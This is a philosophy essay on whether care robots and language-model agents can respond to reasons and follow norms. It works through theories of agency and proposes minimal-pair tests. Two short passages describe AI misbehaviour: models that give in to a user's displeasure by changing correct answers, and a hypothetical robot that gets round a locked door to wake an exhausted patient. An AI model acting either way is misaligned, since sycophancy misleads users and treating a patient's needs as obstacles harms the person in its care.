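# Can Machines Respond to Reasons? Agency and Norms in Robots and AI Systems

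## Reasons, causes and the machines in question

A person who takes an umbrella because it is raining acts for a reason. The rain counts in favour of taking the umbrella, the person sees that it does, and they would have left the umbrella at home on a dry day. Philosophers call the capacity to recognise reasons, and to act differently when the reasons differ, reasons-responsiveness. Many hold that this capacity separates agents from things that merely move. Computer scientists use the word "agent" more freely. The field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes artificial intelligence as the study of agents that receive percepts from an environment and perform actions. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) points out that the textbook never defends the premise that artificial systems are agents, and contrasts this premise with the core tenet of philosophical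 action theory, that agents act on the basis of reasons and that these reasons explain what they do. A robot can easily be an agent in the textbook's sense, but it is much less clear whether it can be one in the philosophers' sense.

### A care robot and a note

For example, a day nurse in a nursing home might instruct a care robot to wake a patient at seven for her medication. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, chooses the robot's next step. The night nurse has left a note by the bed saying that the patient slept badly. The robot leaves the room and comes back at eight.

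The case is invented, but people already live with similar equipment. The University of New Hampshire (UNH, 2026) reported in-home tests of a robot that reminds people with dementia to take their medication. Yan (2026) reports in *Large AI models, terminals transform eldercare* that a language model from the Chinese company Baidu turns older Tianjin residents' spoken requests into service orders, and that 30 percent of the about 22,000 older people around one road there have a desktop care robot. Qiu et al. (2026) surveyed 22 recent studies of care robots and agents that run on broadly similar models.

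The note changed what the robot did. A smear on the camera or a flat battery would too, but neither is a reason. For the note to be a reason for the robot, its effect would have to depend on what the nurse wrote and on how that bears on whether to wake the patient. A cruder robot might have a rule that delays the round whenever a note contains the word "badly". It would also wait after reading that the patient took some news badly last week, and it would not wait if the nurse had written "awake until five". Where a note works as a reason, the same fact has the same effect when it is put in other words or comes from a sleep sensor, and a note about a different patient has no effect. A fact on the other side can also outweigh the note, for example that the drug is useless unless the patient takes it at seven. How much of this a machine must do to respond to reasons, and whether doing all of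 it would be enough, is in dispute.

### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" has several senses here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes them by the question each one answers.

A normative reason for an action is, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" it. The fact that the patient slept badly is a normative reason to let her sleep. It would be one even if the night nurse had written nothing, because the note is only evidence of that fact. A normative reason can be outweighed by others and still count. If the patient must take the drug at seven, somebody ought to wake her, but her bad night still counts for something, perhaps for waking her gently.

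A motivating reason is the consideration an agent actually acts on. Suppose two nurses read the note and tiptoe out, one because the patient slept badly and the other because leaving gives her time for a coffee. The same normative reason applies to both and they behave alike, but their motivating reasons differ.

An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why something happened, including facts the agent never considered. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. An earlier version of the entry adds the fact that he is jealous as another explanation. Nothing favours the murder, since Desdemona is innocent.

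The care robot can be in Othello's position. Suppose the night nurse left the note in the wrong room and this patient slept soundly. Then there was no bad night to favour waiting. The text in the robot's input explains the delay, and so do facts about the robot's training that nobody would mention when discussing the patient's needs. It remains open whether there was also a consideration in the light of which the robot waited. Explanatory reasons don't settle this, because even a landslide has them. Normative reasons raise a further complication, because being a reason is a relation between a fact, an action and an agent. If the robot is not an agent, a real bad night would be a reason for the staff to have the robot wait, but not a reason for the robot to wait.

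Philosophers also disagree about reasons that nobody could have noticed. If the note had slipped behind the bed, some would say that the bad night did not affect what the nurse ought to do. On the objective usage, the bad night was still a reason, and the nurse has an excuse for missing it. This usage suits the study of machines better because it lets us say that a robot missed a reason.

### Conforming to a norm and following it

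A norm is a standard by which conduct can be correct or incorrect, not just usual or unusual. If most patients on a ward wake at seven, one who wakes at nine has done nothing incorrect. But a nurse who gives the wrong dose has acted incorrectly, even if every other nurse on the ward does the same.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees can meet a standard or fall short of it, but the standard comes from the people who set the temperature. Keshet (2026) makes the same point in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is malfunctioning and that it would be odd to call it mistaken. Anything whose output people can assess is subject to norms in this thin sense.

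The trained dog is a harder case. An owner gives a dog treats for sitting at the kerb and withholds them when it bolts, until it sits every time. The norm helps to explain the dog's behaviour, but only because the owner had it in mind when handing out the treats. The dog can sit simply because it has come to expect something good from sitting, without taking it to be the correct thing to do.

Someone who visits a friend on Friday because they promised to is following a norm. In Keshet's account of promising, such a person understands that the promise commits them to the visit, can tell whether they have kept it, and can own the commitment or repudiate it. Following a norm is different from conforming to it, and either can happen without the other. A man who has forgotten his promise but turns up on Friday to borrow a ladder conforms to it without following it. If a woman sets out in good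 time to keep her promise but gets stuck behind an accident, she has followed it as well as anyone could, even though she has not conformed to it.

Observing the behaviour once therefore settles very little, for people or for robots. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and language games, lists a related charge among the sceptics' standing arguments in the debate over moral agency, that current systems act merely in accordance with reasons and never for them. Testing that charge requires some idea of what happens between the note and the waiting.

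### What the machines are

An engineer writes the rules for a programmed robot, such as "go to the bedside at seven" and "if the chart has a 'do not disturb' flag, wait an hour". In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) calls such systems top-down and contrasts them with bottom-up systems, whose developers supply a learning algorithm and an environment and let the rules of behaviour emerge from learning.

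Language models are bottom-up systems. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A sampling procedure picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random from the likelier candidates. Software adds that token to the text, and the computation runs again. The probabilities come initially from prediction training, in which engineers run the network over enormous quantities of human writing. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to raise the probability of the token the human author used.

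A network with only this training continues text, but its output is not necessarily useful. Developers therefore add reward training, which resembles the case of the dog at the kerb. The model produces answers or attempts tasks, a person or another program scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Reward training shapes a policy, which is the rule, learned or programmed, that maps a system's situation to probabilities of its actions. Textbooks write it π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go, got its policy by playing large numbers of games against itself and keeping track of wins and losses, as Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, recount. For a language model, s is the text so far and a is the next token. For the care robot one can describe the policy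 more coarsely: s takes in the instruction, the camera image and the note, and the actions include waking the patient and waiting. To put invented figures on it:

π(wait | instruction) = 0.02
π(wait | instruction and note) = 0.90

The gap between these numbers shows that the note affected the result, but not that it was a reason, since a smear on the camera might have produced a gap of the same size.

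A language model is a policy over words, so it cannot wake anybody on its own. Developers turn it into an agent, in the engineers' sense, by adding software that gives it tools and memory. When the model's output names a tool, such as one for opening the medication chart, messaging the nurse or driving to the bed, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Memory can be as simple as a file that the software saves and later loads, so that Monday's bad night is still in the record on Tuesday. Chai and Railton describe an agent that has learned a user's taste in films. When the user asks for a ticket, the agent checks the showings and reviews without further prompting and buys one.

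They prefer to rate each system on several capacities, including representation, expectation, planning and learning, rather than simply classify it as an agent or not. A motion-sensitive light switch scores close to zero, and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room scores low. Agents that write code or operate a computer are already in commercial use, while robots, they say, remain largely in research and early deployment because perception and movement are still difficult.

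### Why causation does not settle the question

Every step from the note to the robot's waiting has a causal explanation. Light from the paper is converted into pixels, then characters, then numbers. Layers of arithmetic turn the numbers into tokens that lead the software to turn the wheels. A technician could describe the whole sequence without mentioning what the patient needs. The robot may therefore seem to have been merely caused to wait, rather than to have waited for a reason.

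But the nurse fails this test too. Light from the paper reaches her retina, neurons fire, muscles contract, and a physiologist could in principle describe all of it without mentioning the patient's needs either. If a complete causal account rules out acting for a reason, then the nurse never acts for a reason.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that explaining an action by its reasons is compatible with explaining it by its causes. Someone may have two reasons to hoover early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and yet act on only one of them. Davidson held that the reason acted on is the one that caused the action, and he took this cause to be a pair of mental states, a desire and a belief. Most philosophers have since given up the idea that a motivating reason is itself a mental state, since Othello deliberates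 about Desdemona and not about his own beliefs, but they must still explain what makes one of the two reasons the one acted on. Davidson added that the states must cause the action "in the right way", and the care robot shows why. Suppose that processing the note trips a fault, and the robot stands frozen by the door until eight. The note caused the robot to wait, and the bad night was a reason to wait, but the robot did not wait for that reason. Whether an action is done for a reason therefore depends on the kind of causal route that leads from the fact to the action.

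Keshet argues that language models' behaviour comes from statistical correlations and therefore not from recognising reasons as reasons. The same paper grants that free action does not require a gap in the causal order, and it insists that random sampling makes outputs less predictable without making the model their author. The conclusion therefore cannot rest on either the model's computation or the random sampling of its outputs. It depends on two further claims: that nothing in the model is about anything for the model itself, and that the model does not own its outputs as commitments. The appeal to statistical correlations describes how the mechanism arose and how it computes, but does not settle whether such a mechanism could be sensitive to what a fact counts in favour of. The paper's account of training also stops at prediction, omitting the stage at which developers score what the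 model does.

On the other side, *Against Coercion* (2026), which treats AI alignment as a kind of social contract, holds that current language models arguably already show some reasons-responsiveness, because no model could get through a demanding conversation without tracking what its user wants. That may well be true, but tracking someone's reasons falls short of acting on them. A good salesman, for example, tracks the customer's reasons closely but acts on his own. The comparison with the brain doesn't help the robot's case either, because it only removes a bad objection and would do the same for a landslide.

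The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called what a causal explanation leaves out "the logical space of reasons". In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he argued that to call a state knowledge is to place it in this space, where people justify their claims and can be asked to, rather than to describe it empirically. On his view, a person who reports "This is green" expresses knowledge only if that person also knows that such reports are reliable signs of green things. A colour sensor needs no such knowledge to print the right word.

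### From the note to the waiting

Whether the robot's waiting belongs in that space depends on several conditions, and a machine might meet some but not all of them. It also depends on whether agency consists in responding to reasons, which is false according to rival theories of agency.

If a care robot delays a patient's medication because of a note that the patient slept badly, it has to register the bad night as bearing on whether to wake the patient, and weigh it against the hour at which the drug is due. That weighing also has to cause the delay, since a robot that cites the note afterwards may have left because its battery was low. Even if the note did cause the delay, the concern for the patient's sleep might belong to the developers who rewarded it, or to the care home, rather than to the robot. The norms of nursing exist because people hold one another to them, and it is unclear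 whether such norms can bind a machine. The day nurse may want to know why the medication was late, and may expect an answer, and a different course tomorrow if the answer is poor. She and the patient also plan the day together, and the robot may be taking part in that plan or only reacting to each moment as it comes. Finally, if nothing matters to a machine, including the patient's rest, it may be that nothing can be a reason for it.

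## The view that agency is responsiveness to reasons

In an interview with Mölder (2025), *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, the philosopher Emma Borg said that to be an agent is "to be able to respond appropriately to reasons". She thinks adult humans typically do this, though not always properly. Many philosophers hold some version of this view, but they disagree about how often an agent has to succeed and what counts as success. A care robot that delays a patient's medication because the patient slept badly could count as an agent on one version but not on another.

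### What "appropriately" demands

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and morality, used "Reason", with a capital letter, to mean the general capacity to recognise and respond to reasons. Raz (2008) pointed out in *Reason, Reasons and Normativity* that other processes also get creatures to do what they have reason to do. Hunger makes an animal eat, and instinct keeps it away from fire. But each of these deals with one kind of reason, whereas Reason in principle lets us recognise any reason that applies to us. Reason is also reflective, in that people can recognise that a fact is a reason, though they don't have to deliberate every time. An experienced nurse backs away from a sleeping patient without thinking, but she relies on past reflection and can use her rational powers to correct herself if she has misread the situation.

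Raz distinguished reasons from stimuli. Our pupils adjust to the light, which is good for us, but we cannot guide that response by reflection, so the light is only a stimulus. By this test, the night nurse's note would be only a stimulus for the robot if it triggered the delay through a fixed process that nothing else in the system could check or correct.

He also thought that recognising a reason already involves some response to it. People who won't put an apple on a table for fear that it will drop to the floor do not believe that there is a table there. Similarly, someone who accepts a conclusive reason to act, but forms no intention and shows no favourable attitude, has not fully recognised the reason. This response does not require the power to move one's limbs, so a robot with jammed wheels could still have responded to the patient's bad night. Merely storing the words "slept badly"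 would not count as a response.

Failing to respond to a reason is not always irrational. A nurse who forgets the note has a lapse of memory, and Raz did not count memory among the rational powers. Reasons also do not always favor a single action. According to *Beyond Rationalism*, a paper on Raz's theory, in the typical human action no option has the strongest reason behind it. If coming back at eight and at quarter past are equally good, a robot that picks between them at random has not failed to respond to any reason.

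Christine Korsgaard asks for more than a response to a consideration. In *Acting for a Reason* (2008), she argues that a person who acts for a reason is also conscious that the response is appropriate. Her book *Self-Constitution* (2009) adds that agents govern themselves by principles, and that following those principles is part of what acting is, as moving the bishop diagonally is part of playing chess. One principle is to take the means to our ends, and another is Kant's categorical imperative, to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow. For Korsgaard, an action is good or bad according to how well it makes the person who does it into a unified agent. Raz denied that we can derive our reasons from the nature of agency in this way. He thought that the nature of agency explains only why we cannot ignore reasons, and that we have to look at the world to find out what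 they are.

Errol Lord's account is closer to a theory of skill. In *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), Lord holds that being rational consists in responding correctly to the reasons one possesses. To possess a reason, a person must be in a position both to know the fact and to use it as a reason for what it favours. A trainee nurse who sees that a patient's lips are blue but has no idea what to do about it knows the fact but does not yet possess the reason. Someone who responds correctly shows this know-how in the action, which rules out lucky successes. For example, a nurse who lets a patient sleep because she wants a coffee does the right thing, but her action is not creditworthy in Lord's sense. *The Importance of Being in a Position to Know* (Schroeder 2019) explains this notion of creditworthiness as doing what is right for the right reasons.

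Suppose again that the note has slipped behind the bed and the nurse wakes the patient at seven. Raz would say that the patient's bad night was a reason to let her sleep, and that the nurse missed it without being irrational. On Lord's theory, the nurse never possessed that reason. Way notes in *How Important Are Possessed Reasons?* that Lord's theory also makes possessed reasons settle what a person ought to do, so the nurse may have done what she ought to have done.

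The accounts also have different implications for robots. A robot might handle patients' sleep very well in all sorts of circumstances but be unable to represent anything as a reason. It seems able to meet Lord's standard, because know-how does not obviously require thoughts about reasons. It would fail Korsgaard's, because it is not conscious that its responses are appropriate. It would also fail Raz's, because its skill is limited to one kind of reason and it cannot reflect on what it does.

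### Fischer and Ravizza's grades of responsiveness

None of these accounts specifies how many failures an agent is allowed. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza addressed this in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) by defining grades of responsiveness. Their subject was moral responsibility, which is narrower than agency, but later writers have used their definitions for both.

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, describes a driver who steers to the right, unaware that the steering is broken and that the car would have gone right whatever he did. He still guided the car to the right, rather than merely causing it to go there, as he might have by sneezing. Fischer calls this guidance control and thinks that moral responsibility requires only this, not the power to make things go differently, which he calls regulative control.

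The definitions nevertheless refer to what the agent would do in other situations, because those situations reveal something about the process that actually produces the action. A glass that never breaks is still fragile, and we find that out by asking what would happen if somebody dropped it. We have to hold the "mechanism" fixed across these situations. Fischer uses the word to mean the way the action comes about, so ordinary practical reasoning is one mechanism and a neurosurgeon stimulating the brain is another.

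Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the main definitions in full. They are easier to compare with some notation:

S = the possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise
R = the situations in S in which the agent recognises that reason
A = the situations in R in which the agent does otherwise for that reason

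- Weak responsiveness: A contains at least one situation.
- Moderate responsiveness: R forms an understandable pattern and includes some moral reasons, and A contains at least one situation.
- Strong responsiveness: A covers S, or at least the situations in S that are closest to what actually happened.

Requiring strong responsiveness for responsibility is too demanding, because it implies that someone who knows they should get up but stays in bed is not responsible for staying there. Todd and Tognazzini show that weak responsiveness is not enough for responsibility. Suppose a man buys a concert ticket for $50. He would see a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but would not see $6 million as one. He is weakly responsive to reasons, but his grasp of them is too strange to make him responsible.

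Fischer and Ravizza therefore settled on moderate responsiveness. They call recognising reasons receptivity and acting on them reactivity, and they require regular receptivity but only weak reactivity. Reacting in one situation is enough because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any.

Guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own. Hypnosis or secret brain stimulation might give somebody a perfectly responsive mechanism, but we would not hold them responsible for what it produced. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They come to see themselves as affecting the world through their choices, they accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices, and they base both beliefs on evidence. Whether a trained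 machine could meet this condition depends on how its training affects it.

### Grading the care robot

Suppose the robot has read the note and is waiting until eight. In each situation below, something gives it sufficient reason to go in at seven instead. The table shows what three invented robots would do, assuming a log correctly records which reasons each one has recognised.

| Situation at seven | Weakly responsive robot | Moderately responsive robot | Strongly responsive robot |
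|---|---|---|---|
| The chart says the drug is useless after seven | Misses the reason and waits | Recognises it and waits | Recognises it and goes in |
| The note turns out to be about another patient | Misses the reason and waits | Recognises it and waits | Recognises it and goes in |
| The patient is awake and asks for the drug | Misses the reason and waits | Recognises it and waits | Recognises it and goes in |
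| The patient is in pain, which the drug would relieve | Misses the reason and waits | Recognises it and waits | Recognises it and goes in |
| The fire alarm sounds | Recognises it and goes in | Recognises it and goes in | Recognises it and goes in |

A robot that had frozen at the door would wait in all five situations, so it would have no grade of responsiveness. The weakly responsive robot qualifies only because of its response to the fire alarm, and few people would trust it with a patient. The moderately responsive robot is more troubling, because it meets the definition even though it recognises that a patient is in pain and stays outside. Raz would doubt that it had recognised the pain as a reason.

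Critics have made much the same complaint about people. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a man with agoraphobia who has not left his house for ten years. He misses his daughter's wedding next door, but he would run outside if the house were on fire. That makes him weakly reactive to reasons, and he fully understands why he should go to the wedding. Yet it seems wrong to conclude that he has the control that responsibility requires.

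Fischer and Ravizza can appeal to their claim that reactivity is all of a piece, so that if the man can react to the fire, he can react to the wedding. They also allow that an extreme incentive might give someone extra energy or focus and so engage a different mechanism, in which case the man's reaction to the fire is no evidence about his usual one. According to Todd and Tognazzini, many commentators have rejected the claim about reactivity, and Fischer has since argued that the basics of the theory survive without it. But without the claim, a reaction in one situation is no longer enough evidence that the agent could have reacted to the actual reason. The natural repair is to require some pattern in reactivity as well, though a looser one than for receptivity. The moderately responsive robot would then have to go in for some of the first four reasons too.

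The claim is even less plausible for machines than for people. A person may have a general power of self-control that works for weddings and fires alike, but training could link a robot's movements to one fact it recognises and not to another. It is also harder to tell when a robot is using the same mechanism. If engineers wired the fire alarm directly to the motors, we can't learn anything about the process that reads notes from the robot's reaction to the alarm. If one neural network handles both, there may be no obvious boundary between mechanisms. Fischer relies on our intuitions about clear cases, and those cases involve people.

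Todd and Tognazzini's own objection concerns receptivity. They imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friends. He can recognise anyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. If this pattern of recognition is understandable, the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not have seen the reason not to. If it is not, the theory implies that he is also not responsible for slapping someone else, such as Jessica, although he can see why he shouldn't. They consider requiring that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise all reasons of that type, but the problem returns if Tony is blind to a whole type, such as pain. The better repair is to require that the agent can recognise the reason that is actually present. The same would apply to a robot that handles notes well for every patient except one. We would need to know whether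 it can recognise the reason present in a given case, not just that it handles notes well in general.

### Rival accounts of agency

Davidson's theory of reasons also yields a rival account of agency, on which behaviour is an action if a desire and a belief cause it in the right way. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists Davidson among the founders of what it calls the intentional view of agency. Davidson's account and the reasons view often agree, but not always. An addict might open a drawer because he wants a drug and believes it is there, when no reason would have stopped him. Davidson's account counts this as an action, although by Fischer and Ravizza's definitions the addict is not responsive to reasons at all.

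On the causal theory, whether a machine is an agent depends on whether it has beliefs and desires. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) observes that AI systems "are not known to have mental states as historically discussed", and takes this to suggest that they lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency. That inference is hasty, since not knowing whether a system has beliefs is different from knowing that it has none. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* avoids the issue with an account of AI agency that does not require mental states like ours.

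A more general worry about Davidson's theory is that it describes an action as states causing other states and leaves out the agent. The reasons view faces the same worry, because in Fischer and Ravizza's version the mechanism responds to reasons, rather than the person. Their ownership condition is meant to restore the person's role.

Other philosophers have given up looking for a single mark of agency. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, scores systems on five dimensions:

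- Goal-directedness: at the lowest level, talk of goals helps to predict the system's behaviour. At a higher level, the system represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them.
- Autonomy: the system starts its own behaviour and relies on what it has learned.
- Efficacy: the system changes the world without a person's help.
- Planning: the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time.
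- Intentionality: the system acts for reasons.

An agent can score high on some measures and low on others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only through eye movements, scores low on efficacy and high on everything else. The care robot might be nearly the reverse, since it can open doors and fetch medicine but may plan little and may not act for reasons at all.

Dung sets a high standard for acting for reasons. A system meets it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons and then endorse or revise them. Dung leaves open whether a less demanding standard would also suffice. The philosopher Patrick Butlin had argued for one. Some systems trained by reward learn a model of what each action leads to and how valuable the results are. Butlin says that these systems act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and so act for reasons.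 Dung replies that this is only the higher level of goal-directedness. I think the difference is that Butlin judges what counts in favour of an action by the system's goals, while Dung asks whether the system can also assess the reasons themselves.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chai and Railton describe agency in terms of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva has only the beginnings of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is a modest agent. A grain of sand might drift along the same path, but nothing in the sand organises its movement around a task. They treat self-reflection and self-regulation by norms as further capacities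 of more sophisticated agents.

These profiles are better than a yes-or-no test for comparing a larva, a vacuum cleaner and a care robot. But they do not make the reasons view redundant, because a system can score well on most of the other capacities and still respond to very few reasons. For example, a robot whose goal is to get a patient up at seven might find a way round a locked door and turn on the lights when she doesn't stir. It plans well and pursues its goal flexibly, but it treats her exhaustion only as an obstacle, never as a reason not to wake her.

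### Weak will, animals and near-agents

People often act against their better judgement, as when someone decides that it would be best to go to bed and then watches another episode. Raz argues that this person is still an agent, even if agency is a matter of responding appropriately to reasons. They act for a reason, since the episode is entertaining, but not for the reason they think best. Their intention is irrational, and only a creature with rational powers can be irrational. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) also distinguishes the capacity to respond to reasons from the way someone exercises it. Fischer and Ravizza allow for weak will by requiring very little reactivity to reasons.

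Korsgaard has more trouble explaining how irrational and immoral action are possible. If following certain principles is part of what acting is, then breaking them might mean not acting at all. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* lists this explanation as one of her three major tasks. The other two are to show that the principles of practical reason are constitutive of agency and that they entail the principles of morality.

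A robot that recognises that the drug is due but waits anyway might look weak-willed, but it might just be broken. Raz's account suggests a way to tell the difference. People can in principle recognise their own failures as failures. If nothing in the robot treats its waiting as a mistake, even when it has all the relevant facts, there is little reason to call it weak-willed.

Animals and infants create the opposite problem, because they seem to act without being able to reflect on reasons. Raz describes species that respond automatically to changes in air pressure. The pressure is evidence of the coming weather, but these animals do not take it to be a reason for anything. Likewise, food is valuable to them without being a reason for them. Raz also assumes that pigeons have no rational powers, but he says that there is nothing wrong with them. Borg, by contrast, says that infants and certain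 kinds of animals may also act for reasons.

A baby reaching for a cup, or a dog digging up a bone, seems to be acting in some sense. I think it is best to treat the reasons view as an account of one kind of agency, the kind that makes people open to criticism for what they do. A robot that lacks this kind of agency might still be an agent in the way a pigeon is.

In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch raised a different problem for theories like Korsgaard's. He imagined a "shmagent", a being as similar to an agent as possible but without whatever features are essential to agency. Even if those features bring certain norms with them, the shmagent can still ask why it should care about being an agent. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves are good chess moves, but they give me no reason to make those moves unless I have some reason to play chess.

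Some defenders reply that we cannot stop being agents, or that only an agent could ask the question. This does not obviously help, since being unable to stop playing chess would not make winning worthwhile. Others say that no such reason is needed, because if the nature of agency gives agents reasons, they have those reasons even without a reason to be agents. That is a fair answer to the demand for a further reason, but Korsgaard must still show that agency gives us any reasons.

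Raz thought the objection did not apply to his view, because he did not try to derive reasons from agency. He held that evidence would still be evidence, and many things would still be valuable, even if nobody could respond to them. Our rational powers explain only why reasons apply to us. These powers are more like hearing than speech, because they work whether or not we decide to use them. If the care robot turns out to be a shmagent, Korsgaard's norms would not apply to it, but on Raz's view the patient's bad night would still be a reason to let her sleep, and the staff would still have to take it into account.

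### Two arguments that machines can qualify

Hooker (2018) argues in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that an action is behaviour that can be explained both by its physical causes and as the result of deliberation in which the agent had reasons. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the physical explanation, while holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both.

Hooker then imagines a household robot that has not washed the dishes. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are starting to rust and that water would make them worse. The owner asks how it knows, and it says that a mechanic found the rust at a check-up and advised it to avoid water until it could get a protective coating. Hooker says that if the owner can routinely talk to the robot like this, it is rational to regard the robot as an agent, even if it has no feelings and the owner knows its program well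 enough to predict everything it does.

The argument shows that predictability is no obstacle to agency. It is less convincing about what is sufficient for agency, because a robot might give excellent explanations that have nothing to do with why it left the dishes, just as someone can have a good reason for hoovering early but act on a different one. Hooker also holds that unethical behaviour rests on incoherent reasons and is therefore not action at all. This implies that someone who lies purely for convenience does not act, which is difficult to accept, but the argument about the robot does not depend on this claim.

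Maria Sekatskaya argues for a similar conclusion from functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles. In *Against Coercion* she gives five criteria for full digital agency: self-preservation, starting one's own actions, psychological continuity over time, weak reasons-responsiveness and a stable personality. She thinks that agency comes in degrees and that current language models are somewhere in the middle. Most publicly available models do not start actions on their own, but they can reason at length when asked. Animals developed in the opposite order, acting long before any of them could think about reasons.

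Sekatskaya holds that weak responsiveness is enough for humans and machines alike. To show that language models have some, she points out that developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that these aims often conflict. She compares this with being asked for an opinion on a friend's mediocre novel, where no fixed rule determines how much of the truth to tell. She argues that a model has to weigh considerations in context to handle such cases.

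Her standard is too low. Fischer and Ravizza moved beyond weak responsiveness because it admits cases like the man with the concert ticket, and in the table it admits a robot that notices only a fire alarm. But her evidence is stronger than her standard requires. A model that gives sensible advice about many different novels, to many different friends, shows something closer to the understandable pattern that moderate responsiveness requires. Her critics dispute whether that pattern amounts to recognising reasons.

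Keshet denies that language models recognise reasons as reasons, and concludes that they fail even the conditions set by compatibilists, who think free will is possible even if every event has a cause. Keshet correctly adds that producing moral arguments does not show that a model recognises reasons, since someone could recite a moral argument without understanding it. But requiring a model to recognise reasons *as reasons* sets something like Korsgaard's standard. The know-how Lord describes does not clearly require such recognition, and Fischer and Ravizza test for recognition by looking at a pattern across situations.

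*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues, on the opposite side, that the leading models already have considerable normative competence. They can apply general moral commitments to particular cases and govern their behaviour by long documents of principles that go well beyond lists of what is allowed and forbidden. Borg was more cautious in November 2024, noting that a model will very often simply agree when a user says that an answer is wrong. Changing the answer may be a response to a reason if the user has given an argument, but it looks more like giving in to pressure if the user has only expressed displeasure and the original answer was right. *Artificial Persons* argues that if we can tell when a system is not acting from a given reason, that suggests we can also tell when it is. This point applies to both cases.

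## Registering and weighing reasons

Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, which a single decision cannot reveal. If the care robot delays a patient's medication once, the cause might be her bad night, the word "badly" in the nurse's note, or the random sampling of the robot's output. Researchers can separate these causes by giving a model many pairs of cases and checking which differences change its choice.

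### Minimal pairs and control pairs

The two cases in a minimal pair differ in one relevant fact. For example, the patient might have slept badly in both notes, but according to one the drug works just as well at eight, and according to the other it is useless after seven. The two cases in a control pair differ only in wording, such as "slept badly" and "had a poor night". A robot that responds to reasons should make different choices in the two cases of this minimal pair and the same choice in both cases of the control pair.

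Net sensitivity combines the two results:

net sensitivity = share of minimal pairs in which the choice changes − share of control pairs in which the choice changes

Suppose that a robot's choice changes in 80 of 100 minimal pairs and in 30 of 100 control pairs. Its net sensitivity is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, so the minimal pairs alone would overstate it. If the choice had changed in 75 of the control pairs instead of 30, net sensitivity would be only 0.05, and the robot would be reacting mostly to phrasing or chance. A robot that always waits, regardless of the note, scores zero because its choice never changes.

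Net sensitivity does not show whether the choice changes in the right direction. A robot that woke exhausted patients and let rested ones sleep could score 1.00. A low score can also mislead, because a reason can carry weight and still be outweighed. The patient's bad night favours waiting, but if a drug is urgent enough, the robot should go in with or without the note about that night. In such cases it is better to measure the probability that the robot waits. If the note raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.10, it carried some weight even though the robot still usually goes in.

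The control pairs also have to resemble the minimal pairs in everything except the relevant fact. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a language model rewrites an ethical dilemma by changing exactly one irrelevant detail, such as the weather or the decor, and may alter no more than about a tenth of the text. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), which looks for the parts of a network that handle moral content, shows how hard the matching can be. The model has to complete pairs of sentences such as "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" and "Lying to save your public face is morally". The two versions differ by 4.2 tokens on average in the 73 moral pairs, but by 7.7 in the pairs added for other norms, such as etiquette and prudence. If a model reacts more strongly to one set, the number of changed words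 may be part of the explanation.

Pairs of this kind test receptivity and reactivity together. A robot that recognises a patient's pain but stays outside makes the same choice as one that never noticed it. To find out what a model has recognised, researchers also ask it which considerations matter.

### Changes that should make no difference

Logic offers a clean version of the control pair, because whether an inference is valid depends on its form, not its subject. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could reason about what people must and may do. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, got 84 percent of 640 short inferences right without worked examples and 97 percent with one example of each pattern. Without examples, it made more mistakes, as people do, when the sentences contradicted common sense, as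 in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". It got 72 percent of these inferences right, compared with 94 percent when the sentences agreed with common sense.

Some of the errors are less clear. In standard logics of obligation, whatever is obligatory is also permitted. But GPT-4o denied that people who must look after their health "can choose to" do so, because having a choice suggests that the action is optional. Ozeki and colleagues count this as a failure and note that the phrase probably caused it. GPT-4o seems to have read the phrase in its ordinary English sense, so its answer reflects the wording of the test more than the model's grasp of obligation.

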